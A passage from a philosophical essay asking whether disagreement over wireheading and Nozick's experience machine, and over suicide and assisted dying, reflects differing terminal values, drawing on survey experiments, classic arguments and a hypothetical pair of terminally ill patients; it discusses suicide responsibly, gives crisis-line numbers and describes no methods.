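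The psychological conclusion does not establish the one about value. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most people value wealth, but a person who doesn't is not therefore mistaken. In a more careful version of the argument, the value of reality is the best explanation of why so many people care about it for its own sake. A rival explanation is that most people have a terminal value that some people lack, which implies nothing about whether the minority is mistaken. If what is good for a person is getting what he wants, then whether he would be better off in the machine depends on whether he wants to enter it or to live a real life.

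The psychological conclusion alone would defeat the defender of wireheading, who needs everyone to care only about reward. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that people who refuse Nozick's experience machine are also pursuing pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires. His argument requires desires that nobody has observed, since people who refuse knowingly choose the less pleasant life. A weaker version, in which people refuse because they want to avoid the brief distress of plugging in, is more plausible. Nozick told readers to ignore that distress, but people put off going to the dentist to avoid less.

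### Death, illusion and waste

LessWrong members raised three main objections to wireheading in a 2010 discussion and in the 2011 thread. Only some versions of these objections rest on a terminal value.

One participant in 2011 said that wireheading is death. If a person walks into a room, never comes out and never affects anything again, he might as well have died there. If he could leave, it would be no worse than suspended animation. Nozick also called plugging into his experience machine "a kind of suicide".

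Taken literally, this is a factual claim. The philosopher Ben Bramble suggested that because the machine must stop its user from remembering that he plugged in, it might replace his consciousness with a different one. Another philosopher, Christopher Belshaw, thought the changes would have to be drastic, because an ordinary man who suddenly seemed to be running up mountains and writing like Proust would find this odd unless the machine had greatly altered his mind. The usual reply is that Nozick's story implies that the same person survives. Anyone who doubts this can consider whether he would still object to a machine that certainly preserved its user.

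A second version concerns the loss of a person's values. *Complete Wire Heading as Suicide and other things*, another post from the same community, defines full wireheading as a state that deletes most of a person's earlier utility function and that the person would not want to reverse. It concludes that our moral view of suicide or lobotomy should determine our view of wireheading. This conclusion is hasty, because people oppose suicide for different reasons. Someone who opposes it because it ends all enjoyment would not have that objection to permanent bliss.

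The philosopher Richard Arneson devised a case that separates losing one's values from losing contact with reality. A happily married man who loves philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that will replace these attachments with simpler desires, such as watching television. He will be more satisfied with his life and have no false beliefs about it, so a dislike of illusions can't explain a refusal. John Rawls objected that someone ready to exchange any attachment for greater satisfaction would be a "bare person". But a man might accept that description and still take the pill, in which case the disagreement does seem to be about terminal values.

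The third version is that a wirehead no longer acts on the world. A hedonist can reply that a wirehead, unlike a corpse, feels bliss, and that this is the only difference that matters to him. If both sides agree on what the wirehead will feel and do, they have no factual question left.

The second objection is that wireheading gives people only the appearance of achievement. In the 2010 discussion, a LessWrong member argued that once a benevolent artificial intelligence kept everyone safe, people would have no reason to explore or create except enjoyment, which the AI could give them directly. One commenter replied that if he were about to fall off a cliff, he would want someone to pull him back, not alter his brain so that he believed he was safe while he fell.

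This example shows only that false beliefs can be dangerous. The same commenter accepted that he might as well wirehead in a world where nothing he did could make a difference, so his objection was largely instrumental. Nozick has a better example, of a person whose spouse is secretly unfaithful, whose children detest him, and whose friends only pretend to admire his art. He never finds out, and he is happy. Few of us would want this life for our children. Someone who still doesn't want it for himself, knowing that he would never discover the truth, is appealing to a terminal value.

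A defender of wireheading in the 2010 discussion doubted that anyone has such a value. He argued that when we say we value exploration, we mean only that our brains say "yay" to it, so we should make them say "yay" as much as possible. His opponent replied that his brain said "boo" to that. The defender complained that a "boo" could not convince anyone who didn't already share it. He was right, but the same objection applies to his "yay".

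The third objection is that a wirehead uses up resources that could help others. It depends on the interests of other people and on how many resources wireheading would use. The member who began the 2010 discussion thought that direct stimulation would take less energy than an environment for people to play in, so more beings could live in bliss. That conclusion rests on a moral theory about maximising total pleasure, not on what would be right for a particular person. He added that the artificial intelligence could change the preferences of anyone who objected. As in Sotala's example of anti-wireheading, their later contentment would not show that they had been wrong to object.

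One way to test whether a social objection is someone's real reason is to suppose the facts were reversed. In 2010, a commenter objected that a wirehead's friends would miss him and that he would drain resources. Another asked what the first commenter would do if wireheading made everyone else better off. After some thought, the first commenter said he would reluctantly change his mind if the case were strong enough, though he would still prefer a simulated world to a drugged stupor. The participant who raised the objection in 2011 was similarly unsure whether wireheading everyone would be wrong if it could last forever.

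### Asking people to leave the machine

People's stated reasons may not be why they refuse. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking instead whether people would leave an experience machine if they were already in one. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 with 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each version of the story.

*A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes his scenario at length. A Mr Smith rings your doorbell on a Saturday morning, apologises, and explains that neurophysiologists plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. All your experiences so far have come from a program designed to give you pleasure. You can stay and have your memory of the conversation erased, or you can go back to your real life. Some students got a version in which Mr Smith says nothing about that life, while others got one in which he says that you are a prisoner or a millionaire.

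| Real life outside the machine | Chose to leave | Chose to stay |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 54% | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |

In a second experiment, De Brigard took the version with no description of life outside and added a warning that this life was not at all like the one the students had known. This time 59 per cent chose to stay. He concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine because of status quo bias, meaning that they don't want to give up the life they have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he defends this explanation again, adds risk aversion as another factor, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

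Summaries sometimes give only the 13 per cent figure, which comes from the students whose scenario would have returned them to prison. Anyone who values both pleasure and reality might choose a pleasant illusion over a prison cell. The other two results are more informative, although they differ by only one student. With only 24 people in a group, the true figure behind an observed 54 per cent could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

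Half the students turned down the life in Monaco, which is also hard for a hedonist to explain. If they had cared only about pleasure and expected a millionaire's life to provide more of it, they should have left. Perhaps they doubted that it would, or were attached to people they knew. In De Brigard's story, leaving the machine means losing every relationship you have had, or thought you had.

The philosopher Basil Smith made this criticism in 2011. He also objected that De Brigard used small groups and gave few details of how he ran the experiment. In Smith's own version, which emphasised having to start a new life, 71 per cent of a more varied group from two countries chose to stay. His experiments suggest that the loss of relationships makes status quo bias look larger than it is.

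A rough calculation shows how much of the refusal a preference for the status quo could explain. Suppose there are three kinds of people: those who would always choose reality, those who would always choose the machine, and those who would keep whichever life they had. In a survey described below, 84 per cent of people outside the machine refused to enter, so 16 per cent would always choose the machine. Subtracting that 16 per cent from the share of people who stay when they start inside gives the share who would keep whichever life they had.

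| People who start inside | Always reality | Always the machine | Keep the life they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, no description | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| De Brigard, with the warning | 41% | 16% | 43% |
| Basil Smith | 29% | 16% | 55% |

On these figures, attachment to the present life accounts for about one-third to two-thirds of the 84 per cent who refuse. The calculation pools answers from different groups in different countries, so it gives only a rough idea of scale. It also does not show that the attachment is a bias. As with the students and their mugs, a person may love the particular people and projects in her life. But if she would love them just as much in a simulation, what she values is not contact with reality.

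### Distrust of the device and duties to others

The 84 per cent figure comes from *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013). In August 2012 Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 preferred reality. He also asked them to explain their choice.

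About 34 per cent of those who refused rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down or fail to provide the promised bliss. In another 10 per cent, Weijers found signs of an overactive imagination, as when a student called the machine scary or unnatural. The second group is harder to dismiss, because Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as one reason for refusing. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, or that coming out every two years would be depressing.

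Leaving out both the 34 per cent and the 10 per cent removes about 29 of the 66 refusers. That leaves 37 students who refuse and 13 who would enter, so 74 per cent still refuse. On this evidence, admitted distrust of the device explains only a small part of the majority. But people may invent the reasons they give, and someone can distrust a machine without mentioning it.

A participant in the 2011 thread suggested one reason the distrust might be hard to remove. We learn every day to resist easy pleasures, because a person who only watches films and eats well eventually runs out of money, so we don't believe someone who tells us that wireheading will have no long-term downsides. If this is right, telling people to assume a perfect machine may have little effect.

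Weijers therefore wrote a scenario meant to reduce bias. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reproduces it in full. A stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The reader, who has tried a machine and knows that it works, must say which choice is best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

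Of about 80 students given a revised scenario, 54.5 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's version. In a conference talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of a 40-percentage-point difference between the two scenarios to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. The status quo figure is the least secure. The same 12-point gap appears in his 2011 survey, where 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, against 45 of 93 for a stranger who had not, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

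Choosing for a stranger may also be a different question from choosing for oneself. Suppose a woman has an existential ideal, in Gibbard's sense, of living in contact with reality, so she would refuse the machine for herself. But she doesn't think that reason requires everyone to share her ideal, and all she knows about Boris is that he enjoyed himself more in the machine. She can advise him to enter without contradicting herself or revealing a bias.

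The same point applies to *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2019), which reports that some people who would refuse the machine themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Other researchers had treated such answers as evidence that ordinary people are biased, and some philosophers replied that experts would do better. Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the story and found them only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had failed to imagine the case as described. Some philosophers answered that they could not ignore their families, although the instructions were to do so. Some of the inconsistencies he found may not have an innocent explanation.

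Weijers tested the importance of family and friends more directly in his 2018 talk. He offered 140 American adults a machine that worked perfectly and asked them to ignore the effects on everyone else. Forty-two per cent thought it best for them to accept. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. The participants would never have contact with these people again, but inside the machine they would experience meeting improved versions of them. Of this group, 68 per cent accepted.

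The 26-point difference is almost half of the 58 per cent who refused in the first version. Duty can explain part of it, since nobody outside would still depend on the person. But the change also makes ordinary life lonelier. People who switched may have valued their real friends for their own sake and seen no point in reality without them. That would be a terminal value, but a different one from wanting to live in the real world. Moving everyone's friends removes this reason to refuse by changing people's circumstances, not by correcting a mistake.

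### Mood and professional opinion

Weijers also found that, in the group of 140, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as were people more interested in virtual reality. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

If the link with depression is real, depression may distort a person's judgement of what her ordinary life is worth, or she may judge correctly that she has less to lose and more to gain. Asking her again after she recovered would show whether her answer had changed, but not which answer was better for the person she was when she gave it.

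Philosophers reject the machine more often than most of the groups in these experiments. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 13 per cent said they would enter and about three-quarters said they would not. This could be because they have thought about it more carefully. But they also studied from textbooks that for decades treated the experience machine as a decisive argument against hedonism. Weijers lists 28 authors who wrote or implied that it was. A philosopher who has taught the standard answer for years has some reason to keep giving it. Pressure can also lead people to say they would enter, as Nozick suspected when he asked convinced hedonists to recall their first impulse.

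The survey question also left respondents to fill in the details. *Contact with reality*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that we need to know whether the other people in the simulation are conscious, how wrong the user will be about the simulated world and the real one, and whether he knows he is in a machine. Two philosophers who gave opposite answers might still agree about every fully described case.

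### The split that remains

Rowland objected that Weijers had made the machine much more pleasant than Boris's real life. Someone could value reality for its own sake and still think this much extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 (90 per cent) told Boris to choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or assumed it would be safer or more pleasant.

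The survey did not offer "it makes no difference", the answer a consistent hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious flaw. Rowland replies that participants had space to explain their choice, that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and that most wrote that reality matters in itself.

Another difficulty is that choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure. Even a man who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should therefore choose reality, in case it matters too. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, examine arguments of this kind. Rowland's result is good evidence that nearly everyone gives reality some weight or at least allows that it might matter, but it cannot show how much weight they give it.

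The earlier formula, in which a life scores *w* for pleasure and 1 − *w* for contact with reality, fits both results. When two lives are equally pleasant, everyone whose *w* is below 1 chooses the real one, even someone whose *w* is 0.99. When the machine is much more pleasant, the choice depends on each person's *w*. Rowland's 90 per cent and Weijers's 45 per cent who chose reality could therefore come from the same population, whose members all value pleasure and reality but differ in how much of one they would give up for the other.

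These results give the defender of wireheading some support. The defender predicted that people would accept once they had overcome their mistakes, and acceptance rose when researchers reduced distrust of the device and attachment to the present. But it rose only to between 42 and 68 per cent, depending on the story. Those figures are for simulated lives full of adventure and company, whereas the defender was arguing for bare stimulation. The one survey on bare stimulation found 5 per cent in favour, though it asked about the future of humanity, not about a choice for oneself.

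In nearly every version where the machine offered more pleasure, a large group remained on each side, which someone who thinks that terminal values vary can cite as evidence. But the groups were not always made up of the same kind of people, and a share that can move from 16 to 68 per cent when the story changes is a poor measure of anyone's fixed values. Some of the movement is reasonable, because the stories offered different amounts of pleasure and company. Some of it is probably confusion, as Löhr's philosophers suggest. Participants spent only minutes on the question, so these experiments are more like the interview that corrected a few errors than the one that corrected them thoroughly.

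The size of the majority doesn't settle who is right either. If 84 people in 100 refuse because they value something the machine would destroy, they have a good reason to stay out. The other 16 share that reason only if they value the same thing, or if Nozick was right that it matters regardless of what they want, which a survey cannot establish. One commenter under *Contact with reality* valued truth only as a means to other things and would have stayed in the simulation, and nothing in the experiments shows that this was a mistake.

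The check about tastes and ideals is the most likely to distinguish a difference in terminal values from other differences, but neither Mr Smith's offer nor Boris's choice includes it. A researcher would have to ask people who refuse the machine what they would want for themselves if they came to prefer it. A participant in the 2011 thread volunteered an answer. He expected that permanent bliss would content him for the rest of his life if he ever had access to it, but for now he preferred to refuse it and make art. He was right about how the device would feel, but he did not think his future contentment was a reason to accept.

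## Applying the test to suicide

The member of the 2011 discussion who compared disagreement over wireheading with disagreement over suicide added that people make different decisions because of their life circumstances. This weakens the comparison, because circumstances alone could explain the disagreement. A man in constant pain and his healthy neighbour may value the same things and still feel differently about whether to go on living.

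Most people who consider suicide are in a crisis, often with a treatable illness such as depression, and these crises usually pass. Crisis lines and doctors can help people get through them. In the United States anyone can call or text 988 at any hour, and in the UK and Ireland Samaritans answer on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

### What the main positions value

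The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* traces the Western philosophical debate about suicide from Plato to the present. The Roman Stoic Seneca held that living well is good but merely being alive is not. The Stoics thought that a flourishing life requires certain natural advantages, such as health, and that suicide may be justified when someone cannot have them. They also thought that human nature determines what flourishing is, rather than each person's own judgment. Stoics who shared all their terminal values could therefore still reach one verdict about a sick man and another about a healthy one.

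Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, argued that suicide is always wrong because it goes against the natural self-love that keeps us alive, injures the community, and violates our duty to God, who gave us life and has the right to decide when it ends. The third reason depends on a belief about the world as well as a value. Someone who thought that nobody had given him his life could reject this reason and still value gratitude just as much.

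David Hume replied to Aquinas in "Of Suicide", an essay published after Hume's death. He argued that if it were wrong to disturb the order God gave to nature, it would also be wrong to treat a disease or build a house. He thought our duty to benefit society has limits, and that misery can make continued life worse than death. His argument relies on the value of happiness and personal liberty.

Two of Hume's factual claims are also open to doubt. He thought fear of death would stop people from acting without careful thought, which fits poorly with what we know about suicidal crises. He also thought a person might be a burden to others. People in a crisis often believe this about themselves, but their judgement is unreliable, and those they leave behind commonly suffer grief, guilt, anger and loneliness.

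For Kant, our moral duties come from our own rational will, so a person who ends his life to escape something treats the source of morality as a mere means. *Suicide, ethics of* (Edwards, 1998) summarises the charge as treating oneself as a thing rather than a person. Some recent scholars doubt that Kant meant the prohibition to be absolute. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci finds the argument unconvincing however one reads it. In *The philosophy of suicide* (Pigliucci, 2013), he sides with Hume and the Stoics, and holds that a life is valuable to the person living it if it allows such things as pleasure, relationships and personal goals.

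Seneca and Hume make the verdict depend on how a person's life is going, while Aquinas and Kant do not. Aquinas and Kant think we ought to obey God or respect reason whether we want to or not, so their arguments could support a single verdict without shared terminal values.

### Velleman on what a person may trade

The most developed modern argument of this kind comes from David Velleman. He was starting a year of chemotherapy when he heard another philosopher defend the right to smoke and die early. He felt insulted, and he tries to explain why in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999).

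He accepts that we should usually defer to a person's considered judgement about what is good for him. That person generally knows best, and his likes and dislikes partly determine what is good for him. Respect may even require us to let him make mistakes. But Velleman denies that anyone may end his life just to gain a benefit or avoid a harm. His argument has five steps:

1. Something is good for a person if it is rational to want it for his sake.
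2. So what is good for him matters only if he matters.
3. His own worth can't consist in being good for somebody, because we could then ask why that somebody matters.
4. A value that depends on another value can't outweigh it, just as a means can't be worth more than the end it serves.
5. So nobody may trade his own existence for benefits, just as nobody may sell himself into slavery, whatever the price.

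Velleman supports the second step by describing self-hatred. A person who has done something shameful may feel worthless, and then how his life goes no longer seems to matter to him. On Velleman's account, this person has lost his sense of a value he still has. His opinion of his own worth carries no more weight than anyone else's, so other people can tell him he is wrong without being paternalistic.

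The philosopher Frances Kamm objected that some conditions, such as pain so bad that it becomes the focus of a person's whole life, may overshadow the great value of being a person. Velleman agrees that death may be permissible in her example, but for another reason. Velleman argues that such pain prevents someone from choosing any aim except relief, so it has already destroyed the rational agency that gave him his dignity. His death is justified because he can no longer live with dignity, not because he would be better off.

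The fourth step is the most doubtful. Caring about someone normally includes wanting what is good for him. If his interests matter for his sake, it is not obvious why his worth should make it wrong for him to act on them. Velleman replies that we should respect a person's worth, which is different from promoting his interests. But he admits he has not fully defended his assumption that the value we appreciate when we care about someone is the same one Kant said we must respect.

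### What is good for a person and what he may do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four questions about suicide: whether it is morally permissible, whether it is rational, whether other people should try to prevent it, and whether the state should. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone might think that a particular suicide would violate no duty but would be a terrible mistake, and that friends should therefore step in.

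Velleman holds the opposite combination of views. He thinks it is immoral to end one's life for one's own benefit, but he is not sure he would use force to stop someone solely for that reason. He would not help either, because he thinks it is wrong to help with a wrong act.

A "right to die" can also mean several things. A *liberty right* means that a person has no duty to refrain from suicide. A *right of non-interference* means that others must not stop him. A *claim right* means that others may have a duty to help him. Campaigns for doctors' assistance often seem to be about a liberty right, but they need something closer to a claim right.

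Pigliucci thinks that others may not use force to prevent a suicide if two conditions are met. The person must be able to make an informed decision, which excludes someone who is clinically depressed or in financial trouble that others could relieve. The person must also have weighed the effects on family and friends. If either condition is not met, family, friends and the state may intervene. Most people in a suicidal crisis don't meet both conditions, so even a philosopher who accepts a right to suicide can support preventing nearly all the suicides that doctors and crisis lines try to prevent.

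Only the question of what is good for the person bears directly on whether terminal values differ. Two people could agree completely on the answer and still disagree about whether a doctor should help.

### What people tell surveys

In May 2026, Gallup (2026) asked American adults whether various acts were morally acceptable or morally wrong. About 750 people answered each question, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points.

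| | Morally acceptable | Morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 21% | 70% |
| Doctor-assisted suicide | 49% | 45% |

Gallup (2024) found much the same two years earlier, when 22 per cent accepted suicide and 53 per cent accepted doctor-assisted suicide. In 1998 Edwards judged that the more permissive view of the Enlightenment philosophers was becoming very widely accepted. His judgment does not fit American opinion on suicide in general, though it comes closer for assisted death.

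In 2024, Gallup found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted doctor-assisted suicide to be legal, while 53 per cent thought it moral. If both figures are right, at least 13 per cent thought the law should allow something that they did not call morally acceptable.

The World Values Survey asks people to rate acts from 1, never justifiable, to 10, always justifiable. The World Values Survey (2023) reports answers about suicide from Germany in 2017 and 2018, and the World Values Survey (2024) reports answers from Slovakia in 2022. The World Values Survey also asked the question in Uruguay that year. King's College London treats answers from 1 to 3 as "not justifiable", 4 to 7 as "maybe justifiable" and 8 to 10 as "justifiable", which gives these results:

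| | Not justifiable | Maybe justifiable | Justifiable | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 47% | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Slovakia | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| Uruguay | 63% | 21% | 13% | 4% |

Uruguay had more people than Slovakia at both ends of the scale, so calling either country simply stricter would be misleading. People are more accepting of euthanasia. In Czechia in 2022, the World Values Survey found that only 9 per cent thought euthanasia was never justifiable, whereas 42 per cent of people in Slovakia said that about suicide.

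*Trust increases euthanasia acceptance*, a study of European survey data, found an average rating for euthanasia of 4.5 out of 10, with national averages from 1.5 in Kosovo to 6.8 in Denmark. People also differed widely within countries. The standard deviation of the answers was 2.8 in Denmark, not much less than the 3.2 for all the countries together. Danes mostly share a health service, a legal system and a language, so differences between countries can't account for all the disagreement.

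Attitudes have also changed quickly. In the UK, the share of people who called suicide justifiable rose from 6 per cent in 1981 to 19 per cent in 2022. King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* notes that the vast majority still thought it unjustifiable. The rise may only mean that people have become less willing to condemn those who die by suicide, not that more of them think death would be good for them. Sanders argues in *Should we be worried about a rise in the perceived justifiability* that preventing suicide requires people to talk about it, and that talking requires tolerance.

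### Two patients with the same prognosis

The seven checks are easier to apply to two people than to the surveys, which mix different people, questions and situations. Suppose Ellen and Martin have the same incurable cancer, and their doctors expect both to die within about four months. Both have good care and families who would support either choice. Ellen has asked for an assisted death, which is legal where they live. Martin doesn't want one and thinks Ellen shouldn't have one either.

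The first check is whether people are answering the same question. In *Americans Are of Two Minds About the “Moral Acceptability” of Suicide*, Wesley J. Smith (2026), who campaigns against assisted suicide, finds it paradoxical that Americans answer Gallup's two questions so differently, because he thinks both are about the same issue. He is right that the gap needs explaining, but the word "suicide" itself implies a judgement. Most people say that Hitler died by suicide and Socrates did not. Gallup has suggested that its question about whether doctors' help should be legal gets less support than its question about euthanasia because the legality question contains the words "commit suicide".

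Professional bodies also disagree about whether to call medical aid in dying suicide. The American Medical Association, which opposes the practice, calls it "physician-assisted suicide", while the American Association of Suicidology distinguishes it from suicide (Leppert, 2026, *About 6 in 10 Americans don't have moral objections to medical aid*). Martin may believe that Ellen is planning a suicide, and Ellen may deny it, even if they agree about everything else.

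The gap may also come from a difference in circumstances, which the second check covers. Gallup's question about suicide doesn't specify the person's age or health, so one respondent may imagine a depressed teenager and another a dying grandmother. Mentioning a doctor, as the question about doctor-assisted suicide does, makes people more likely to imagine the grandmother. Forty-nine per cent of Americans accept doctor-assisted suicide and only 21 per cent accept suicide in general, so at least 28 per cent apparently accept the first but not the second. These people can't be relying on the principle that it is always wrong to end one's own life. Ellen and Martin pass this check because their illness, care and prospects are alike.

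The third check concerns facts. When King's College London (2024) asked 2,063 adults in England and Wales for their reasons, 72 per cent of opponents of assisted dying said the risk of vulnerable people coming under pressure was very important to them. This concern is largely a prediction, which supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's remark that disputes over euthanasia may rest on different expectations about society. The European study also found that people with more trust accept euthanasia more readily, which fits this explanation because someone who distrusts doctors has more reason to expect abuse. If Martin objected only because the law might harm other patients, he and Ellen could agree about what was good for her.

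Religious beliefs are harder to classify. Leppert reports that 35 per cent of 8,937 Americans surveyed in May 2025 said it was morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help. The figure was 60 per cent among white evangelical Protestants and 5 per cent among atheists. Atheists can believe that human life is sacred, but few seem to conclude from this that assisted suicide is wrong. Much of the opposition therefore probably depends on beliefs about God, or on growing up among people who hold them. Lifeway (2025) also reports that Americans who accept the Bible's authority are the least likely to call doctor-assisted suicide moral. If Martin objects because he believes that God forbids it, he and Ellen disagree about a fact, but an interviewer cannot settle it.

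The interviewer can reverse the starting point by asking Martin about a treatment that would give him four more months in the same condition. If he would refuse to lengthen or shorten his life, he has to explain why its expected length is the right one. He may answer that declining treatment lets the illness take its course, while an assisted death does not. That would be a principle about how death comes about, not an attachment to things as they are. The interviewer should also ask Ellen about the treatment and, if she would eagerly accept it, find out what she expects the extra four months to bring that her present four will not.

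### How long a suicidal wish lasts

The fifth check, asking again at another time and in another mood, is the most important one for suicide. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (2002), by David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House, reviewed 90 studies of people who had come to medical attention after harming themselves. Typically, about 2 per cent died by suicide within a year and about 7 per cent over more than nine years, so more than nine in ten did not die by suicide in that time. The group's risk was still far higher than other people's, which is why care after a crisis matters.

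Some of the people in those studies had harmed themselves without wanting to die. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) partly avoids this problem. He followed up 515 people in California who had been stopped during a suicide attempt, some of them decades earlier. About nine in ten had not since died by suicide or other violent means.

The most intense part of a suicidal crisis can be very short. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients soon after a suicide attempt for *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009). Nearly half said that the thoughts leading to the attempt had begun ten minutes or less beforehand. The figure is imprecise because the patients were recalling a time of great distress and some had thought about suicide before. But it is hard to reconcile with Hume's confidence that people would attempt suicide only after careful deliberation.

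Survival doesn't prove that someone's wish to die has gone. Some survivors have suicidal thoughts for years, and some change their minds because their circumstances improve or treatment works. None of this makes the original wish a terminal value. If a woman wants to die because she expects her despair to be permanent, and it lifts with treatment, she was mistaken about her future. She and the friend who urged her to get help may have agreed all along that a life without despair was worth living.

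Even a lasting wish to die is seldom a wish for death itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no compelling example of someone who wanted only to die. Suicidal people want relief from pain or anguish, or to protect someone else, and believe, rightly or wrongly, that death is necessary to achieve this. Death therefore has instrumental value for them, and it makes sense to look for another means to the same end. For someone in despair there are usually several, including treatment, practical help and time. Many suicidal people are also ambivalent and wish to live as well as to die, so an outsider has no good reason to treat only the wish to die as their true value.

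The comparison with wireheading fails for most suicides because a person in a suicidal crisis usually expects a much worse future than he would actually have, while a person who refuses permanent bliss may correctly foresee what it would be like.

### Lasting requests for assisted death

Ellen's request is different because no treatment will prevent her death, and the law gives doctors time to find out whether she means it. According to Leppert, Illinois and New York have recently joined 11 other states and the District of Columbia in allowing seriously ill people to end their lives with a doctor's help. New York's governor signed its law in February 2026. Most states still ban the practice.

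Oregon, which passed the first such law in the 1990s, requires the patient to be an adult who can make medical decisions and whose illness will probably cause death within six months. The patient must ask more than once, and two doctors must confirm that the patient qualifies. Dutch law does not require a terminal illness, but a doctor must be satisfied that the patient's suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement. People in different countries may therefore picture different patients when they answer a survey question about "assisted dying".

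Oregon recorded 367 deaths under the law in 2023. According to the Oregon Health Authority, doctors reported that 92 per cent of these patients were concerned about losing autonomy, 88 per cent about being less able to do things that made life enjoyable, and 64 per cent about losing dignity. Far fewer were concerned about inadequate pain control. In the King's College London survey of the British public, by contrast, 85 per cent of supporters gave a less painful or distressing death as a very important reason, compared with 72 per cent for being able to choose how and when to die.

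The Oregon figures are better evidence of patients' values than the public's guesses are, but they don't show which concern was decisive, because doctors choose from a list and can report several concerns for each patient. They also don't separate ends from means. A woman may fear losing her independence because she values it for itself, because she would be bored, or because she thinks her daughter would have to give up work. Independence is a terminal value only in the first case, and the third may have a practical solution.

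Even a lasting request is not always settled. By 2023, about a third of the people who had obtained permission under the Oregon law had not used it. Some died of their illness first, and others may have changed their minds. Depression can also accompany a fatal illness and last for months, so doctors have to look for it and treat it even when a patient has asked repeatedly.

### Pressure, independence and duty

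Ellen's family says it will support whatever she decides, but the interviewer should still speak to her alone, because patients may ask to die if they believe their relatives want it. Velleman raises a further worry, that simply offering people the option may remove some of what makes their lives worth living. If a patient was content to let others look after her but now feels she has to justify staying alive, the law would have changed her circumstances rather than revealed her values.

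Martin may be under pressure too, because his friends at church might be shocked if he chose as Ellen has. Opinion also varies with politics. In the May 2025 survey that Leppert reports, 55 per cent of conservative Republicans called the practice wrong, against 12 per cent of liberal Democrats. But people do not always share their group's view. Among American Catholics, 59 per cent did not think the practice morally wrong, although their church forbids it.

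For the last check, the interviewer asks Martin what he would want if he came to want an assisted death as much as Ellen does. If he would want to receive it, he may only be reporting his present preference, but if he would hope that his doctors refused, he has an ideal in Gibbard's sense. The interviewer asks Ellen what she would want if she got used to depending on others, as many people with serious disabilities do, and came to value that life. Most people would say that she should then have the care and live. If she would want this too, she has no ideal of independence that should override what she comes to feel, and her doctors have a reason to find out whether she might adapt.

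Suppose Ellen and Martin go through all seven checks, neither is depressed or under pressure, and they still disagree. Their remaining disagreement could be about the value of life itself. The interviewer can ask Martin whether he would want his body kept alive if he would never be conscious again. If he would, he values being alive apart from anything he might experience. Otherwise, he probably values the conversations and mornings he still has. Ellen may value them too but give them less weight than her independence, much as people differ in how they weigh pleasure against contact with reality.

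Religious duty might also remain. Martin may obey God as a means to his own good, because he thinks God knows what is best for him. Or he may want to be faithful however much it harms him. An interviewer could ask whether he would still obey if he were sure that obeying would make his last months worse and bring him nothing afterwards. Martin may reject the question because he can't imagine a God who would ask that of him. So the interviewer may never learn whether Martin and Ellen differ in their terminal values or only in their beliefs.

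Martin could be right about Ellen even if their terminal values differ. If Velleman's argument is sound, her wish to remain independent doesn't entitle her to end her life for her own benefit, and her illness alone doesn't change that. He makes an exception only for people who can no longer live with dignity, by which he means people who are losing their rational agency, not those who need help to wash or dress. By that standard, many of the patients in Oregon's reports asked too soon. Someone who thinks a person's good depends on her own values would reply that Ellen has understood her situation and that Velleman has named a value she does not share.
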